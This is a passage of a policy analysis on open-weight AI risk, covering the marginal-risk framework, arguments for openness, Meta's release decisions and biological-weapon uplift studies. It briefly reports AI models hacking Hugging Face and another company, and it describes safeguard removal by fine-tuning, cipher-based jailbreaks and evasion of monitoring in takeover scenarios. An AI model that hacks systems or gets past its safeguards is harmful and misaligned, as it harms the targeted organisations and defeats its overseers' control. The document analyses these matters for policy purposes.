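Kapoor and colleagues then used the six steps to assess earlier research, choosing one study for each of seven kinds of misuse. Each study analysed the misuse and discussed openness. They chose Hazell on spear phishing, Seger and colleagues on cyberattacks, Musser on disinformation, Gopal and colleagues on biological weapons, Ovadya and Whittlestone on voice cloning, Lakatos on intimate imagery, and Thiel and colleagues on child sexual abuse material. The table gives their verdict on each study at each step.

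| Misuse | Threat | Existing risk | Existing defences | Evidence of marginal risk | Ease of defence | Uncertainty and assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spear phishing | Clear | Partial | Absent | Absent | Partial | Absent |
| Cyberattacks | Partial | Absent | Partial | Absent | Partial | Absent |
| Disinformation | Clear | Partial | Absent | Absent | Partial | Clear |
| Biological weapons | Clear | Absent | Partial | Absent | Absent | Absent |
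| Voice cloning | Clear | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Clear |
| Intimate imagery | Clear | Partial | Absent | Partial | Partial | Absent |
| Child sexual abuse material | Clear | Clear | Clear | Clear | Clear | Clear |

Six of the seven analyses are incomplete, and four offer no evidence of marginal risk. The complete one, by Thiel and colleagues, is an example of what Kapoor's group wanted. It starts with a baseline, finding that photorealistic computer-generated images made up less than 1% of the abuse material on the forums examined. It then describes the laws and detection systems already in place and sets out what open image generators add. Offenders can make new images of children they have already abused, and can claim that real photographs are fake. Moderators and police must sort through more and more realistic pictures to find children in danger. Thiel and colleagues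 also found that most of the generated material came from versions of Stable Diffusion, and that users had disabled its watermarking.

The survey has its own weaknesses. One study per topic cannot represent a whole literature, and Kapoor and colleagues do not explain why they chose these seven over others that met their criteria. The voice-cloning paper dates from 2019, so it could not have contained evidence about the open models of 2023. Kapoor and colleagues also did not require the studies to compare open models with anything else, so they marked some studies on a question those studies were not designed to answer.

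Kapoor and colleagues write that an incomplete analysis does not on its own demonstrate that open models add to society's risk, though it is not necessarily flawed. For example, Lakatos's study of intimate imagery scored only "partial" for evidence of marginal risk and "absent" on two other steps, yet Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk when they drew on other sources.

### How the Seger paper scored on cyberattacks

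Seger and colleagues discuss several dangers, but Kapoor's group scored only their discussion of cyberattacks. It gave partial credit for identifying the threat, because Seger and colleagues describe the creation of malicious software very broadly and do not specify who would create it. It gave no credit for existing risk, because Seger and colleagues do not say which kinds of attack they mean, how common these already are or what damage they do.

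Seger and colleagues did better on defences, earning partial credit on both existing defences and the ease of adding new ones. They mention bug bounties, which are rewards for people who report security flaws, and acknowledge that open models can advance safety research. Kapoor and colleagues wanted them to explain how much these defences help and whether defenders could use language models themselves.

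Seger and colleagues received a mark of "absent" for evidence of marginal risk. They gave no evidence that open models had contributed to attacks by helping people write malware, and they did not compare open models with the internet or with closed models whose safeguards a user had defeated. They also received no credit for stating their assumptions, because they called their view of the balance between attackers and defenders tentative but did not examine it for cybersecurity in particular.

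Some of these criticisms are stronger than others. Seger and colleagues could have strengthened their case in 2023 by describing existing attacks and likely attackers. It is less reasonable to expect evidence of past incidents, because they were writing about models that did not exist yet. The relevant evidence would be a forecast of what future models will add, with reasons that others can check, but they gave little of that either.

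The two groups disagree more deeply about what to do while the evidence is missing (marked "absent" in the table). Kapoor and colleagues advise policymakers to fund independent research, and to consider further intervention if it shows that the marginal risks are significant enough to warrant concern. They would impose heavy compliance costs on open developers only with sufficient justification. Seger and colleagues think the missing evidence is itself a reason for caution, including testing models before release, because nobody can undo a release.

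Research can settle this only if it is finished in time. If a good study takes a year and developers release a more capable model every few months, each study will cover a model that people have already downloaded.

### What the framework leaves out

Kapoor and colleagues state that their framework does not provide a way to weigh the added benefits of an open release against the added risks, and that it does not count what society loses if a developer withholds a model. The framework helps estimate the right side of the inequality in the previous section, but not the left. A developer could follow all six steps, find a moderate marginal risk, and still not know whether to release the model.

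Kapoor and colleagues accept that the framework also cannot account for risks that nobody has thought of yet. They note, too, that identifying a defence does not ensure that anyone will build it. To reduce the harm from intimate imagery, for instance, model developers would have to coordinate with social media companies and sites that share customised models, such as Civitai.

In a footnote, Kapoor and colleagues exclude AI takeover scenarios, which they call speculative. Seger and colleagues also describe the abilities that would matter most in a takeover, such as evading monitoring, as speculative, but they keep them on their list of concerns. Kapoor and colleagues' framework would need some changes to cover takeover, because its first step is to identify a malicious person and that person's resources. If the model itself were the threat, the assessor would have to describe its abilities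 and opportunities instead.

Their definition of marginal risk is also narrow in that it covers only intentional misuse. It leaves out careless companies that build on a faulty model and never install the fixed version, a risk that was a large part of Seger and colleagues' argument.

### Marginal compared with what?

Both papers define marginal risk by comparison with closed models or with older technology, which are two different measures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that some risk stood at 100 before language models existed, rose to 115 when companies began to offer closed models, and would rise to 120 after an open release. The open model would add 20 compared with older technology but only 5 compared with closed models. Judging whether language models are dangerous requires the first figure, but a developer choosing between an API and open release needs the second.

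A harder problem arises when the baseline changes with every release. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review by an international group of experts, a "high-level consensus" had emerged since May 2024 that the risks of openness should be judged by marginal risk. But the review also warned of a "boiling frog" scenario, in which a series of small increases in risk leads people to accept a level they would have refused at the start. It credited the warning to a 2024 report for Demos, a British think tank, by Seger, the lead author on the other side of the dispute, and O'Dell.

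The problem builds up over successive releases. If the risk starts at 100 and each of five open releases raises it by 4% over the previous level, it ends at about 122.

| Release | Risk level | Increase over the last level | Increase over the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | | |
| First | 104.0 | 4% | 4.0% |
| Second | 108.2 | 4% | 8.2% |
| Third | 112.5 | 4% | 12.5% |
| Fourth | 117.0 | 4% | 17.0% |
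| Fifth | 121.7 | 4% | 21.7% |

If five successive releases each raise the risk by 4%, a regulator who objects only to increases above 5% will allow them all, although together they raise the risk by about 22%. Eighteen such releases would double it. If the regulator instead sets a limit of 10% above the starting level, the third release would exceed it. This is why the 2025 review recommended that companies or regulators first settle on a stable level of tolerable risk.

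Kapoor and colleagues' paper contains two replies. First, their method allows comparison with baselines other than the status quo, including hypothetical ones, so an assessor can compare the fifth release with a world in which none of the five took place. Second, defences change too, so the fifth step of their method is to assess how society would respond to the added risk. If better defences cut the risk by 4% after each release in the example, the risk stays at about 100. The 2025 review makes the same point about resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm.

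A more general defence of looking at one release at a time is that withholding a fifth model does not remove four comparable ones that are already available. In the example, withholding it keeps the risk at 117 instead of letting it rise to 121.7. A developer that withholds its model because the total risk has become too high gives up all the benefits of release and prevents only that small increase.

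That defence works for a single developer but not for a government. Each of the five developers can truthfully say that its release adds only 4%, but a rule covering all five could have prevented the whole increase. The marginal risk of one release is therefore the right figure for a company deciding about its own model, provided that others will release theirs regardless. A government needs to estimate the combined effect of all the releases its rule would allow. The first reply helps only if assessors use a fixed baseline, which Kapoor and colleagues permit but don't require.

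### Marginal risk in 2025 and 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still presents marginal risk as one approach to assessing open models, but with more reservations than its predecessor. It cautions that estimating how a model will change risk after its release is complex and depends on context, and that small increases can compound over successive releases even if each looks acceptable. Its sources for this point include a 2025 workshop paper by Alaga and Chen, *Marginal Risk Relative to What?* The report also estimates that leading closed models were less than a year ahead of leading open ones on prominent benchmarks. As that gap narrows, open models can do more, so comparing them with closed models becomes a weaker guide to their absolute danger.

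OpenAI's first open-weight language models since GPT-2 are an example. Before releasing them in August 2025, the company tested the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, on practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) recounts that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model. Open models that the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had already published did about as well.

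Compared with those earlier open models, the release added very little in this respect. But the best models on the test, open and closed, were within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Comparing the new model only with earlier open ones would not show how close the whole group had come to expert level. OpenAI also fine-tuned its models as an attacker might and reported that they stayed below its threshold for high capability. That threshold does not change when a competitor releases a model, so this second test partly answers the boiling-frog objection.

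The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends testing open models against existing tools and closed models, but finds that most evaluations still do not do so systematically. It adds that even a good comparison at release cannot establish how much harm may follow, because people will go on modifying the model. Its example is DeepSeek-R1, whose stronger reasoning makes misuse more practical if users can get past its safeguards, and which further fine-tuning can make less safe. Developers should therefore repeat the relevant tests after any material change, such as giving a model new tools.

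Marginal risk can also grow after an open release, because developers of closed models can fix them for every customer. If a closed model was just as easy to misuse on the day of the release, the marginal risk that day was close to zero, but it grows with each fix that the open copies do not receive.

More than two years after Kapoor and colleagues asked for better evidence, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still cites them for the view that nobody knows how much risk open models will add compared with closed ones. Some proposals already base scrutiny on that comparison. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reserves the most intensive testing, outside audits and monitoring for open releases that exceed the best closed models. This is a sensible way to set priorities, since such a release would give the public capabilities it did not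 have before. But unless developers also had to stay below a fixed limit, a model just behind the best closed ones would fall into a lower category of scrutiny, however dangerous those closed models had become.

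## The case for openness as the default

Kapoor and colleagues asked how much risk open models add but offered no way to weigh that risk against the benefits. In the spring of 2024, Eiras and colleagues weighed the two in a conference paper and then in a longer report, and concluded in favor of openness. They want developers to be free to publish models and encouraged to do so responsibly, and in the longer report they extend this to systems far more capable than any that existed in 2024. Companies and nonprofits that build or host open models had been making similar arguments since 2023, and they had more at stake.

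### Near, mid and long term

Eiras and colleagues divide the future of generative AI into three stages, defined by events instead of dates. In the near term, people experiment with existing methods. In the mid-term, people adopt those methods widely and developers scale them up without radical improvement. Eiras and colleagues expected AI agents, which take actions as well as produce text, to spread during this stage. The long term brings dramatically greater capabilities, though they accept in the longer report that it may never come.

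In the conference paper, Eiras and colleagues recommend openness only for the near and mid-term. This limit is hard to apply because they give no test for when capabilities have become dramatically greater. In July 2026, for example, a rogue OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, according to The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). The hack could reflect the spread of agents that they expected from ordinary scaling, or it could be a sign that the long term has begun. The mid-term is also relatively safe partly by definition, since any scaling that produced radically more dangerous models would fall outside it.

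The longer report matters because, if its argument about the long term succeeds, the advice is the same on both sides of the line, so nobody needs to know where the line falls.

### Twelve gains and two losses

In the longer report, Eiras and colleagues compare open models with closed ones in four areas of impact and mark each effect as positive or negative.

| Area | Gains from openness | Losses from openness |
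|---|---|---|
| Research, innovation and development | Advances research; could cost users less; easier to customise; gives developers more control | None |
| Safety and security | Lets more people develop safety methods | People can make the models produce unsafe content; developers cannot roll models back or force updates |
| Equity, access and usability | Easier to use and obtain; could reduce global inequality; can serve diverse communities; helps democratise development | None |
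| Broader societal aspects | Earns trust through transparency; can reduce copyright disputes; can save energy | None |

The score of twelve to two is weak evidence by itself, since one serious loss could outweigh a dozen modest gains. In addition, several of the gains are forecasts. Eiras and colleagues acknowledge that large organisations save far more from open models than small ones do, and that few open models had an interface as easy to use as ChatGPT's. They expected companies that host open models to close both gaps.

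Their definition of openness causes a bigger difficulty. Unless they specify otherwise, they use "open source" to mean that the weights, code and data are all public. But their own grading of 45 language models showed that developers who publish weights usually withhold much of the rest. Meta, for instance, published the weights of Llama 2 but not its reward model, which scores answers while a model is being trained to match human preferences. Without the data, outsiders can't settle what copyrighted material went into a model or fully reproduce its training. Both of the losses, however, follow from publishing the weights alone, so an open-weight release brings all the losses in the table but only some of the gains.

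Eiras and colleagues partly blame this skew on companies that call open models fundamentally unsafe and so discourage other developers from publishing. That may explain why some developers keep their weights private, but it doesn't explain Llama 2 well, because its developer published the weights and withheld the training data. Commercial secrecy and the copyright lawsuits that Eiras and colleagues mention seem more likely reasons for withholding the data.

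Like Seger and colleagues, they count irreversibility as a drawback, but they think it will shrink with time because attackers should find old open models less useful as better closed models with better monitoring appear. This is doubtful, since an attacker who wants help with a crime may well prefer a weaker model that never refuses and that nobody monitors. The argument also holds only while closed models stay well ahead, and in the conference paper the same group expected the gap between open and closed models to narrow significantly.

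### Real and perceived risks

Eiras and colleagues think much of the debate confuses real risks with perceived ones. They use "perceived risk" to mean a theoretical danger that people assess without considering the obstacles an attacker would face, often by analogy with nuclear energy or synthetic biology. To separate the two, they ask how good the analogy is, what safeguards already exist, and how much skill and money an attacker would need.

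Eiras and colleagues also divide threats into informational ones, such as fraud and disinformation, and material ones, such as biological and nuclear weapons. Material threats could do the most damage, but the group argues that the main obstacle is acquiring controlled materials and equipment, and a language model does little to help with that. Informational threats leave traces that defenders already know how to spot, such as unusual network traffic or large numbers of fake accounts.

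This resembles Bommasani and colleagues' argument about bottlenecks and has the same weakness. Eiras and colleagues grade the safeguards against each threat as "good", "very good" or "excellent", but they assign the grades by judgement rather than measurement. They rate the skills and resources needed to attack an individual or a low-profile target as "medium" for both nuclear and biological weapons, and those needed for an attack at scale as "very high" for both. These ratings look odd because separating small attacks from large ones makes less sense for a contagious disease, which may spread beyond the first few people infected.

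Their treatment of cyberattacks has dated faster. In May 2024 they wrote that there was no evidence that AI could discover zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws unknown to the software's maker). They concluded that open models added little risk, but warned that progress in AI could change this. A policy of openness by default has to still make sense after such changes, because models that have been published remain available.

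They make one notable exception to openness, writing that researchers who build highly specialised AI tools for biological engineering should limit access to them where possible. So even the academic paper most favourable to openness accepts restricted access for a model that is dangerous enough. They disagree with Seger and colleagues about which models are that dangerous, and in particular about whether a general language model could ever be.

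In both papers Eiras and colleagues also dispute four common claims for closed models: that they have inherently stronger safeguards, that developers can always cut off access, that regulators can make closed developers safe, and that the provider must address every safety problem. Their evidence is good. Users have bypassed closed models' safeguards by paying for fine-tuning or by writing requests in a cipher or another language. An early customer of the French company Mistral leaked a 70-billion-parameter model. Some customers also run closed models on their own premises, where the developer may be unable to withdraw them.

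But the claims are easy to refute because they are absolute. A developer that can usually cut off a dangerous user has an advantage over one that never can, even if some models leak. Eiras and colleagues themselves cite several studies in which closed models posed fewer safety and security risks than open ones, though they expected the difference to narrow as attacks on closed models and safeguards on open ones improved. Seger and colleagues had already allowed for leaks and for misuse through APIs, so these rebuttals lower the estimate of the added risk from open release but don't reduce it to zero.

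### Existential risk: the argument in steps

Most supporters of openness defend it for present models. Eiras and colleagues also claim that openness would lower existential risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning the risk of human extinction or an irreversible global catastrophe. They define AGI as a system that performs well on a wide range of cognitive or information tasks, and call any discussion of its effects highly speculative.

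Their argument depends on what they call technical alignment, which means that an AI system behaves as its creators and providers intend. A system can be aligned in this sense and still harm everybody else, if its creators want it to. They consider two cases. In one, AGI arrives before anyone has worked out technical alignment:

1. Nobody could contain an AGI that nobody can control, so it would hardly matter whether its developer had published the weights.
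2. The way to lower the risk is therefore to work out alignment before AGI arrives, or to delay AGI until someone has.
3. Openness helps with both. Many more scientists could work on alignment, and failures in early systems would come to light sooner and might delay the dangerous ones. People could also use open systems to watch how closed ones behave.
4. Open release therefore lowers the risk.

Seger and colleagues could accept much of this argument, since they also want outsiders to do safety research. But it is weaker as a case for releasing AGI itself. Scientists can learn about alignment from open models that fall well short of AGI, so the argument supports releasing those models and gives little reason to release the first dangerous system. The claim about containment is also too broad. A misaligned system might not be powerful enough to escape, and a developer could shut down such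 a system on its own servers but not on other people's. Finally, Eiras and colleagues don't consider that openness might speed up capabilities research as much as alignment research, which would leave less time before AGI arrives.

In the other case, developers know how to align AGI when it arrives:

1. An aligned AGI does what its creators and providers want, which may not be what its users or humanity want.
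2. If one company or government had the only AGI, nobody else could oversee it effectively. Eiras and colleagues point to cigarette, drug and social media companies that allegedly put profit before their customers' well-being.
3. If everyone had AGI, regulators could use it to keep companies in check, and consumers could use it to protect their own interests.
4. Open release therefore helps keep a balance of power and lowers the risk of a catastrophe caused by whoever controls AGI.

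They add that open AGI might help societies find better ways to resolve conflicts and act together on problems such as climate change. They believe this is the only path to AGI that could guarantee safety, though they say the necessary technology is out of reach.

### The lone attacker

A balance of power works between parties that have something to lose and know who their opponents are. A company that cheats its customers faces regulators, courts and competitors afterwards. Someone who wants to kill large numbers of people may expect to die in the attempt or hope never to be identified, so the threat of retaliation does not deter them. Eiras and colleagues list bioterrorism among the possible causes of an existential catastrophe, but in the balance-of-power argument they discuss only companies, governments, regulators and consumers.

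An invented example shows how much this omission could matter. Suppose ten people would use a highly capable model to attempt a catastrophic attack, and each has a 1% chance of succeeding. If anyone can download the model, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. If the developer keeps the weights private and its controls stop eight of the ten, the chance is about 2%. Suppose too that the risk of a catastrophe caused by whoever controls the model is 8% if it is closed and 3% if it is open. The table adds the two risks, ignoring their small overlap, and also shows what happens if better defences cut each attacker's chance of success to 0.1%.

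| Defences | Release | Abuse by the controller | Lone attackers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Closed | 8.0% | 2.0% | 10.0% |
| Weak | Open | 3.0% | 9.6% | 12.6% |
| Strong | Closed | 8.0% | 0.2% | 8.2% |
| Strong | Open | 3.0% | 1.0% | 4.0% |

An open model is much safer than a closed one if the world can defend itself well when the weights come out, but less safe if it cannot. Eiras and colleagues could therefore be entirely right about the danger of concentrated power and still be wrong to recommend open release.

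Advocates of open release could answer that a widely available AGI would strengthen the defences, since hospitals, software companies and governments would have it too. That would help, but how much depends on the kind of attack. Defenders can use AI to find and repair software faults fairly quickly, but against a new disease they also need vaccines, factories and people willing to be vaccinated, and these take time even when the scientific problem is solved. Restricted access might also give defenders the same help without giving it to attackers.

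### The open-source organisations and the EU AI Act

Organisations that build and host open models had made a narrower case a year earlier. On 26 July 2023, EleutherAI published *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* with Creative Commons, GitHub, Hugging Face, Open Future and LAION, a nonprofit that releases large datasets and models. According to Open Future's announcement of the same title (2023), the paper responded to the European Parliament's version of the Act, which contained new rules for foundation models. The organisations wanted to influence the final negotiations between the EU's institutions.

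Proponents of openness argue that it helps safety because outsiders can examine a system properly only if they can access its parts. They cite Lensa, an app that turned users' photographs into flattering illustrations and produced sexualised images of women. Lensa used Stable Diffusion, whose training data came from a public LAION dataset, so a reporter could search that data and find specific images that encouraged the behaviour. Closed image generators show similar biases, but outsiders can do much less to trace their causes. Open access also lets researchers check a developer's claims about performance, which are hard to disprove when only the developer can run the tests.

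The economic argument is that open collaboration lets people without a large company's budget build large models, which others can then adapt for a fraction of the original training cost. For example, the BigScience project trained BLOOM on a French public supercomputer.

The organisations also thought that volunteers could not meet some of the duties in the Parliament's text. EleutherAI and its co-signatories object to four of them:

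- A quality management system, which they call the biggest obstacle, usually presupposes a finished product and staff who know the law.
- The duty to involve independent auditors might mean hiring expensive specialists, though outsiders can already examine an open model.
- Developers who borrow computing power cannot accurately log the energy and other resources it uses, because only its provider can.
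- Someone would have to keep the documentation for ten years, and a loose group of volunteers may not last that long. EleutherAI itself had no legal existence for nearly three years.

GitHub's *How to get AI regulation right for open source* describes the worry that the EU AI Act would regulate open projects as if they were commercial products.

The organisations supported some regulation and wrote that openness and transparency alone are not enough to ensure good outcomes. They proposed basic duties of transparency, data governance, documentation and risk assessment for every foundation model put on the market or into service. Heavier duties would apply to models that companies deploy commercially or that exceed a threshold set by a new EU AI Office.

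However, they also asked lawmakers to clarify that uploading a model's components to a public repository does not count as putting them on the market. Together, the two requests seem to exempt a developer that only publishes a very capable model's weights from even the basic duties. The exemption makes sense for a volunteer project whose models are mainly for research. Seger and colleagues would object that publishing the weights cannot be undone, so it is a strange step to exempt from all duties.

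According to Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, the final Act exempts providers of open general-purpose models from some of its obligations, but the exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

### Zuckerberg's 2024 letter

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the best-known industry case in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, a letter published with Meta's Llama 3.1 models on 23 July 2024. He called the largest model, which had 405 billion parameters, the first open-source model at the frontier. He predicted that open-source AI would develop as Linux had, the free operating system that overtook the closed versions of Unix sold by large technology companies.

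On safety, he distinguished unintentional harm from intentional harm. He argued that open models should cause less unintentional harm because many people can examine them. On intentional harm, he addressed the lone attacker more directly than Eiras and colleagues had. He accepted that individuals might one day use AI to create entirely new dangers, but argued that if everyone has models of a similar generation, governments and large institutions can stop small attackers because they will have far more computing power to run their models. He gave the example of Meta's social networks, where the company's larger AI systems catch people who use smaller ones.

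That is a better argument than a general appeal to balance, because it identifies an advantage that defenders would keep after an open release. But social networks are a favourable example because Meta owns the platform, sees every post and can delete accounts, while nobody has comparable control over a city's hospitals or a private laboratory. Computing power also helps most when the defence itself is done by computers.

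Zuckerberg also argued that closing American models would not keep them from China, because stealing files small enough to fit on a thumb drive is fairly easy. This is a safety argument too, and it resembles Seger and colleagues' expectation that weights will leak often. It is weaker for lone attackers, who have no intelligence service to steal the files for them. A state that steals a model may also keep it to itself, while publication makes it available to anyone.

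In a separate part of the letter, Zuckerberg was candid about Meta's business reasons. Apple had restricted what Meta could offer on iPhones, and Meta did not want to depend on a competitor's AI. If many developers built on Llama, the resulting tools and cheaper hardware would improve Meta's own products. Because Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, it lost less revenue by publishing them than OpenAI or Anthropic would. Critics of openness use the same facts to argue that open release can entrench a large firm.

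Meta's reasons for publishing its models would apply equally to a harmless model and a dangerous one, so they don't bear on whether a particular model is safe to publish. Companies that oppose open release may also have business motives. Eiras and colleagues suspect that market leaders exaggerate the risks of open models for economic reasons, and a company that sells access certainly gains if its competitors cannot give their models away. These motives don't settle whether either side's arguments are right. But Meta's reasons are grounds for predicting that its policy would change if it began to sell access or came to regard its models as too valuable to share.

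### What Meta did next

In July 2025, a year after the letter, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced because of the risks of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, read this as a sign that Meta might scale back its releases. According to Mint's *Meta open sources Muse Glimmer AI model*, Meta returned to closed models after reorganising its AI work as Meta Superintelligence Labs. It kept the weights of its Muse Spark models private and offered the models as a paid service.

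On 10 August 2026, Meta partly reversed course by publishing the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters for AI agents that run on a user's own computer. *Meta launches open AI model* (Davison, 2026) reports that it needs a single consumer graphics card and has an Apache 2.0 licence. That licence would earn all five points on Eiras and colleagues' scale, compared with three for Llama 3's. But users do not get everything that went into making the model, according to The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision*. Meta also promised to publish the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2 in the following weeks, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026).

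In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg argues that no single superintelligence could be benevolent to everyone, since people's values conflict, and that safety depends on spreading the technology widely. He imagines that one person has a superintelligent lawyer, which would be unfair, and then that everybody has one, which would make justice fairer than it is now. Because a court case has two known sides and a judge, the example supports a balance of power between people who must answer to each other, but it is of little help in judging the risk from an attacker who never appears in court.

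Zuckerberg's cybersecurity example fits the problem better because it is a real case of restrictions getting in a defender's way. After an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face in July, the company defended itself with a Chinese open-weight model because closed models restrict cybersecurity work, according to The Straits Times. Chan and Ortutay (2026) note in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that the essay came out days after one of Meta's models hacked another company.

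Zuckerberg makes two concessions in the essay that bring him closer to advocates of caution. He expects defenders to have more computing power and sometimes more advanced models than the public, which means someone must withhold those models for a time. He also proposes that leading developers give the government early access to unfinished models so that its engineers can fix weaknesses before release. He asks for humility about biological and chemical weapons because there are few precedents for judging how likely an attack is.

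He also uses "balance of power" differently from Eiras and colleagues. They want regulators and consumers to be able to align a system to their own interests, which requires access to the weights. Zuckerberg's main plan is to give everyone a personal AI agent, with a free version for billions of people and an auction in which others pay for more computing power. Meta could do all this from its own servers without releasing the weights. People would then have wide access to AI while Meta kept control of it, which is what Eiras and colleagues warn against.

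Business considerations are less visible in Zuckerberg's essay than they were in 2024. PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* (2026) observes that the essay leaves out advertising, which pays for Meta's computing power and brought in $59.36 billion in a single quarter. Zuckerberg does argue that the world will be better balanced if Meta leads, because most other developers build AI for companies and governments. This claim about safety also promotes Meta. He is more direct about competition with China, whose start-ups lead in open-weight models, and he asks the US government to ease the restrictions on training data that he believes hold American developers back.

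Meta's conduct since 2024 fits both a safety explanation and a commercial one. A company worried about misuse would publish a small model before a large one, and so would a company that wanted to sell access to the large one. Zuckerberg now decides model by model, a change from 2024 that is hard to reconcile with openness as a fixed principle. Better evidence may come from Meta's new release procedure. According to Axios, Meta's independent directors will have the power to approve the safety criteria and review whether each release meets them. If Meta publishes those criteria and its test results, outsiders can check whether it withholds models because they fail the tests or to sell access to them.

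## Biological weapons: what the studies showed about added risk

Biological attacks are too rare for researchers to measure the effect of language models by counting them. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a report for the US research organisation RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) note that a database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over fifty years contains only 36 that used a biological weapon, with a median death toll of zero. Researchers instead give people a harmless stand-in for part of the work of an attack and test whether a model helps. When Kapoor and colleagues published their framework for marginal risk in February 2024, the dispute over biological risk rested largely on three such studies, which both sides cited.

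### A hackathon without an internet-only group

*Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, October 2023) describes a hackathon in which 17 people, from beginners in biology to graduate students, played bioterrorists. They had one to three hours to find out how feasible it would be to obtain a historical pandemic virus, which the researchers chose because it would probably fail to spread today. They questioned two versions of Llama 2's largest model. The "Base" version was Meta's own. Other developers had fine-tuned the "Spicy" version to answer anything, and the researchers trained it further on virology papers.

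The researchers told the 17 participants to be open about their murderous intentions, and 11 kept strictly to this instruction. Even Llama 2's imperfect safeguards caught blatant requests, so the researchers reasoned that such requests would show how a future model with near-perfect safeguards would behave.

The Base version almost always refused, while the Spicy version nearly always tried to help. No participant gathered everything needed, though one came very close, and all but one found the Spicy version much more helpful. Removing the safeguards cost about $200. The extra training on virology papers cost about $20 and did not make the model more capable. This result fits Seger and colleagues' view that removing refusals is easier than adding abilities.

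Gopal and colleagues concluded that releasing the weights of more capable future models would give more people the ability to obtain biological weapons, however good the original safeguards were. They granted that openly releasing the models of 2023 arguably did not yet do more harm than good. They wanted developers who release weights to carry insurance against catastrophes that others cause with the released models.

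The hackathon measured how much the safeguards held back, but not how much the model added to what people can find online, because every participant had both a model and internet access. Suppose, with invented numbers, that participants found six of the ten pieces of information a person needs with the Spicy version and one with the Base version. The Spicy version would have added nothing if a third group with only a search engine had also found six, but four pieces if that group had found two. The hackathon's results would have been the same either way. Kapoor and colleagues made this criticism, and also faulted the paper for not considering how far people can get by defeating the safeguards of closed models.

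Gopal and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. They argued that even if the information was available elsewhere, a model saves people from searching many pages, explains difficult material to non-experts and helps them judge quickly whether an idea is feasible, and that people are more likely to attempt what looks easy. The hypothesis is reasonable, but testing it requires comparing the time and success of people who have a model with those of a group that does not.

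### RAND's twelve teams

Mouton and colleagues formed 12 teams of three researchers and gave each team one of four invented scenarios, such as a doomsday cult seeking a global catastrophe. For comparison, one team in each scenario had only the internet, while the other two also had one of two language models, which the report does not name. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write a plan for an attack.

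Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless) on biological and operational feasibility. The researchers combined the two scores by taking the square root of their product, because an attack must be feasible in both ways. A plan with scores of 5 and 1 therefore gets 2.2, less than the 3.0 for a plan that scores 3 on both.

The teams with only the internet averaged 3.52 and the teams with a model averaged 3.30. If the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). None of the plans was good enough for an effective attack.

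The study had so few teams that it could have detected only a large effect. Mouton and colleagues estimate that they could have detected a difference of about one point, and that detecting a difference of 0.22 points would take a sample ten times as large. Applying Welch's t-test to their published scores gives a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better. The experiment therefore could not rule out an improvement of 0.8 points, which would have raised the average internet-only score by more than a fifth.

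Differences between teams also seem to have mattered more than access to a model. The researchers added three teams to one scenario. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and their plans received the lowest and third-lowest of all 15 scores. The third was expert at getting around models' safeguards and received the highest score, 5.24, but its success came mainly from reading academic papers. Its plan also did not go through the final round of judging, which had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average.

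Mouton and colleagues mainly conclude that planning a biological attack was beyond what language models could help with in 2023. The low scores and the chat records give this some support, but the comparison does not justify so strong a conclusion. They are more careful in their closing pages, where they write that the results "could not disprove the existence of risk".

The experiment is also limited as a guide to decisions about open weights, because the researchers did not test fine-tuned models or models without safeguards. One of their two models refused so many questions that its users went back to search engines, and someone with a copy of the weights can remove those refusals. The second model answered more readily, but the teams that used it scored lowest on average, at 2.96, and some of its users complained of having to check its answers. So refusals were probably not the only reason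 the models were unhelpful in 2023.

### OpenAI's hundred participants

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) appeared in the same month as the RAND report and describes a larger experiment. Patwardhan and colleagues recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 people with at least one university course in biology. They randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use the internet and GPT-4. Participants had up to five hours to answer five questions, one on each stage of creating a biological threat. Specialists graded the answers without knowing who had used the model.

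The experts given GPT-4 used a special version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Of all the participants in the early studies, they were the most like people using a capable model with its safeguards removed, and they gained the most.

| Average gain with GPT-4, on a 10-point scale | Experts, version without refusals | Students, standard version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

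The experts and students used different models, so it is impossible to tell whether the experts gained more because they asked better questions or because their model answered every question. The students did spend a noticeable amount of time trying to get around refusals.

OpenAI reported that none of the gains was statistically significant, but that result depends on its correction for multiple comparisons. Making many comparisons will produce some apparent effects by chance, so researchers usually require stronger evidence for each. With 50 comparisons, for instance, they might require a p-value below 0.001 instead of 0.05. OpenAI adds in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had assessed that measure alone, without a correction.

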